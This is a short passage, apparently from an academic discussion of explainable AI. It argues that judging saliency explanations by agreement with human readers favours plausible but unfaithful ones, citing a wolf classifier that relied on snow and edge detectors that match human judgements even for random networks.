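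Agreement with human readers measures how plausible an explanation is, and it can favour the explanations most likely to hide a fault. For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, it could favour a heatmap that highlights the animal's face. Adebayo and colleagues warn of the same confirmation bias with edge detectors, whose output often matches what a person considers relevant. An edge detector could do well in a comparison with human judgements on photographs of a single object, although its output is the same for every network, trained or random.
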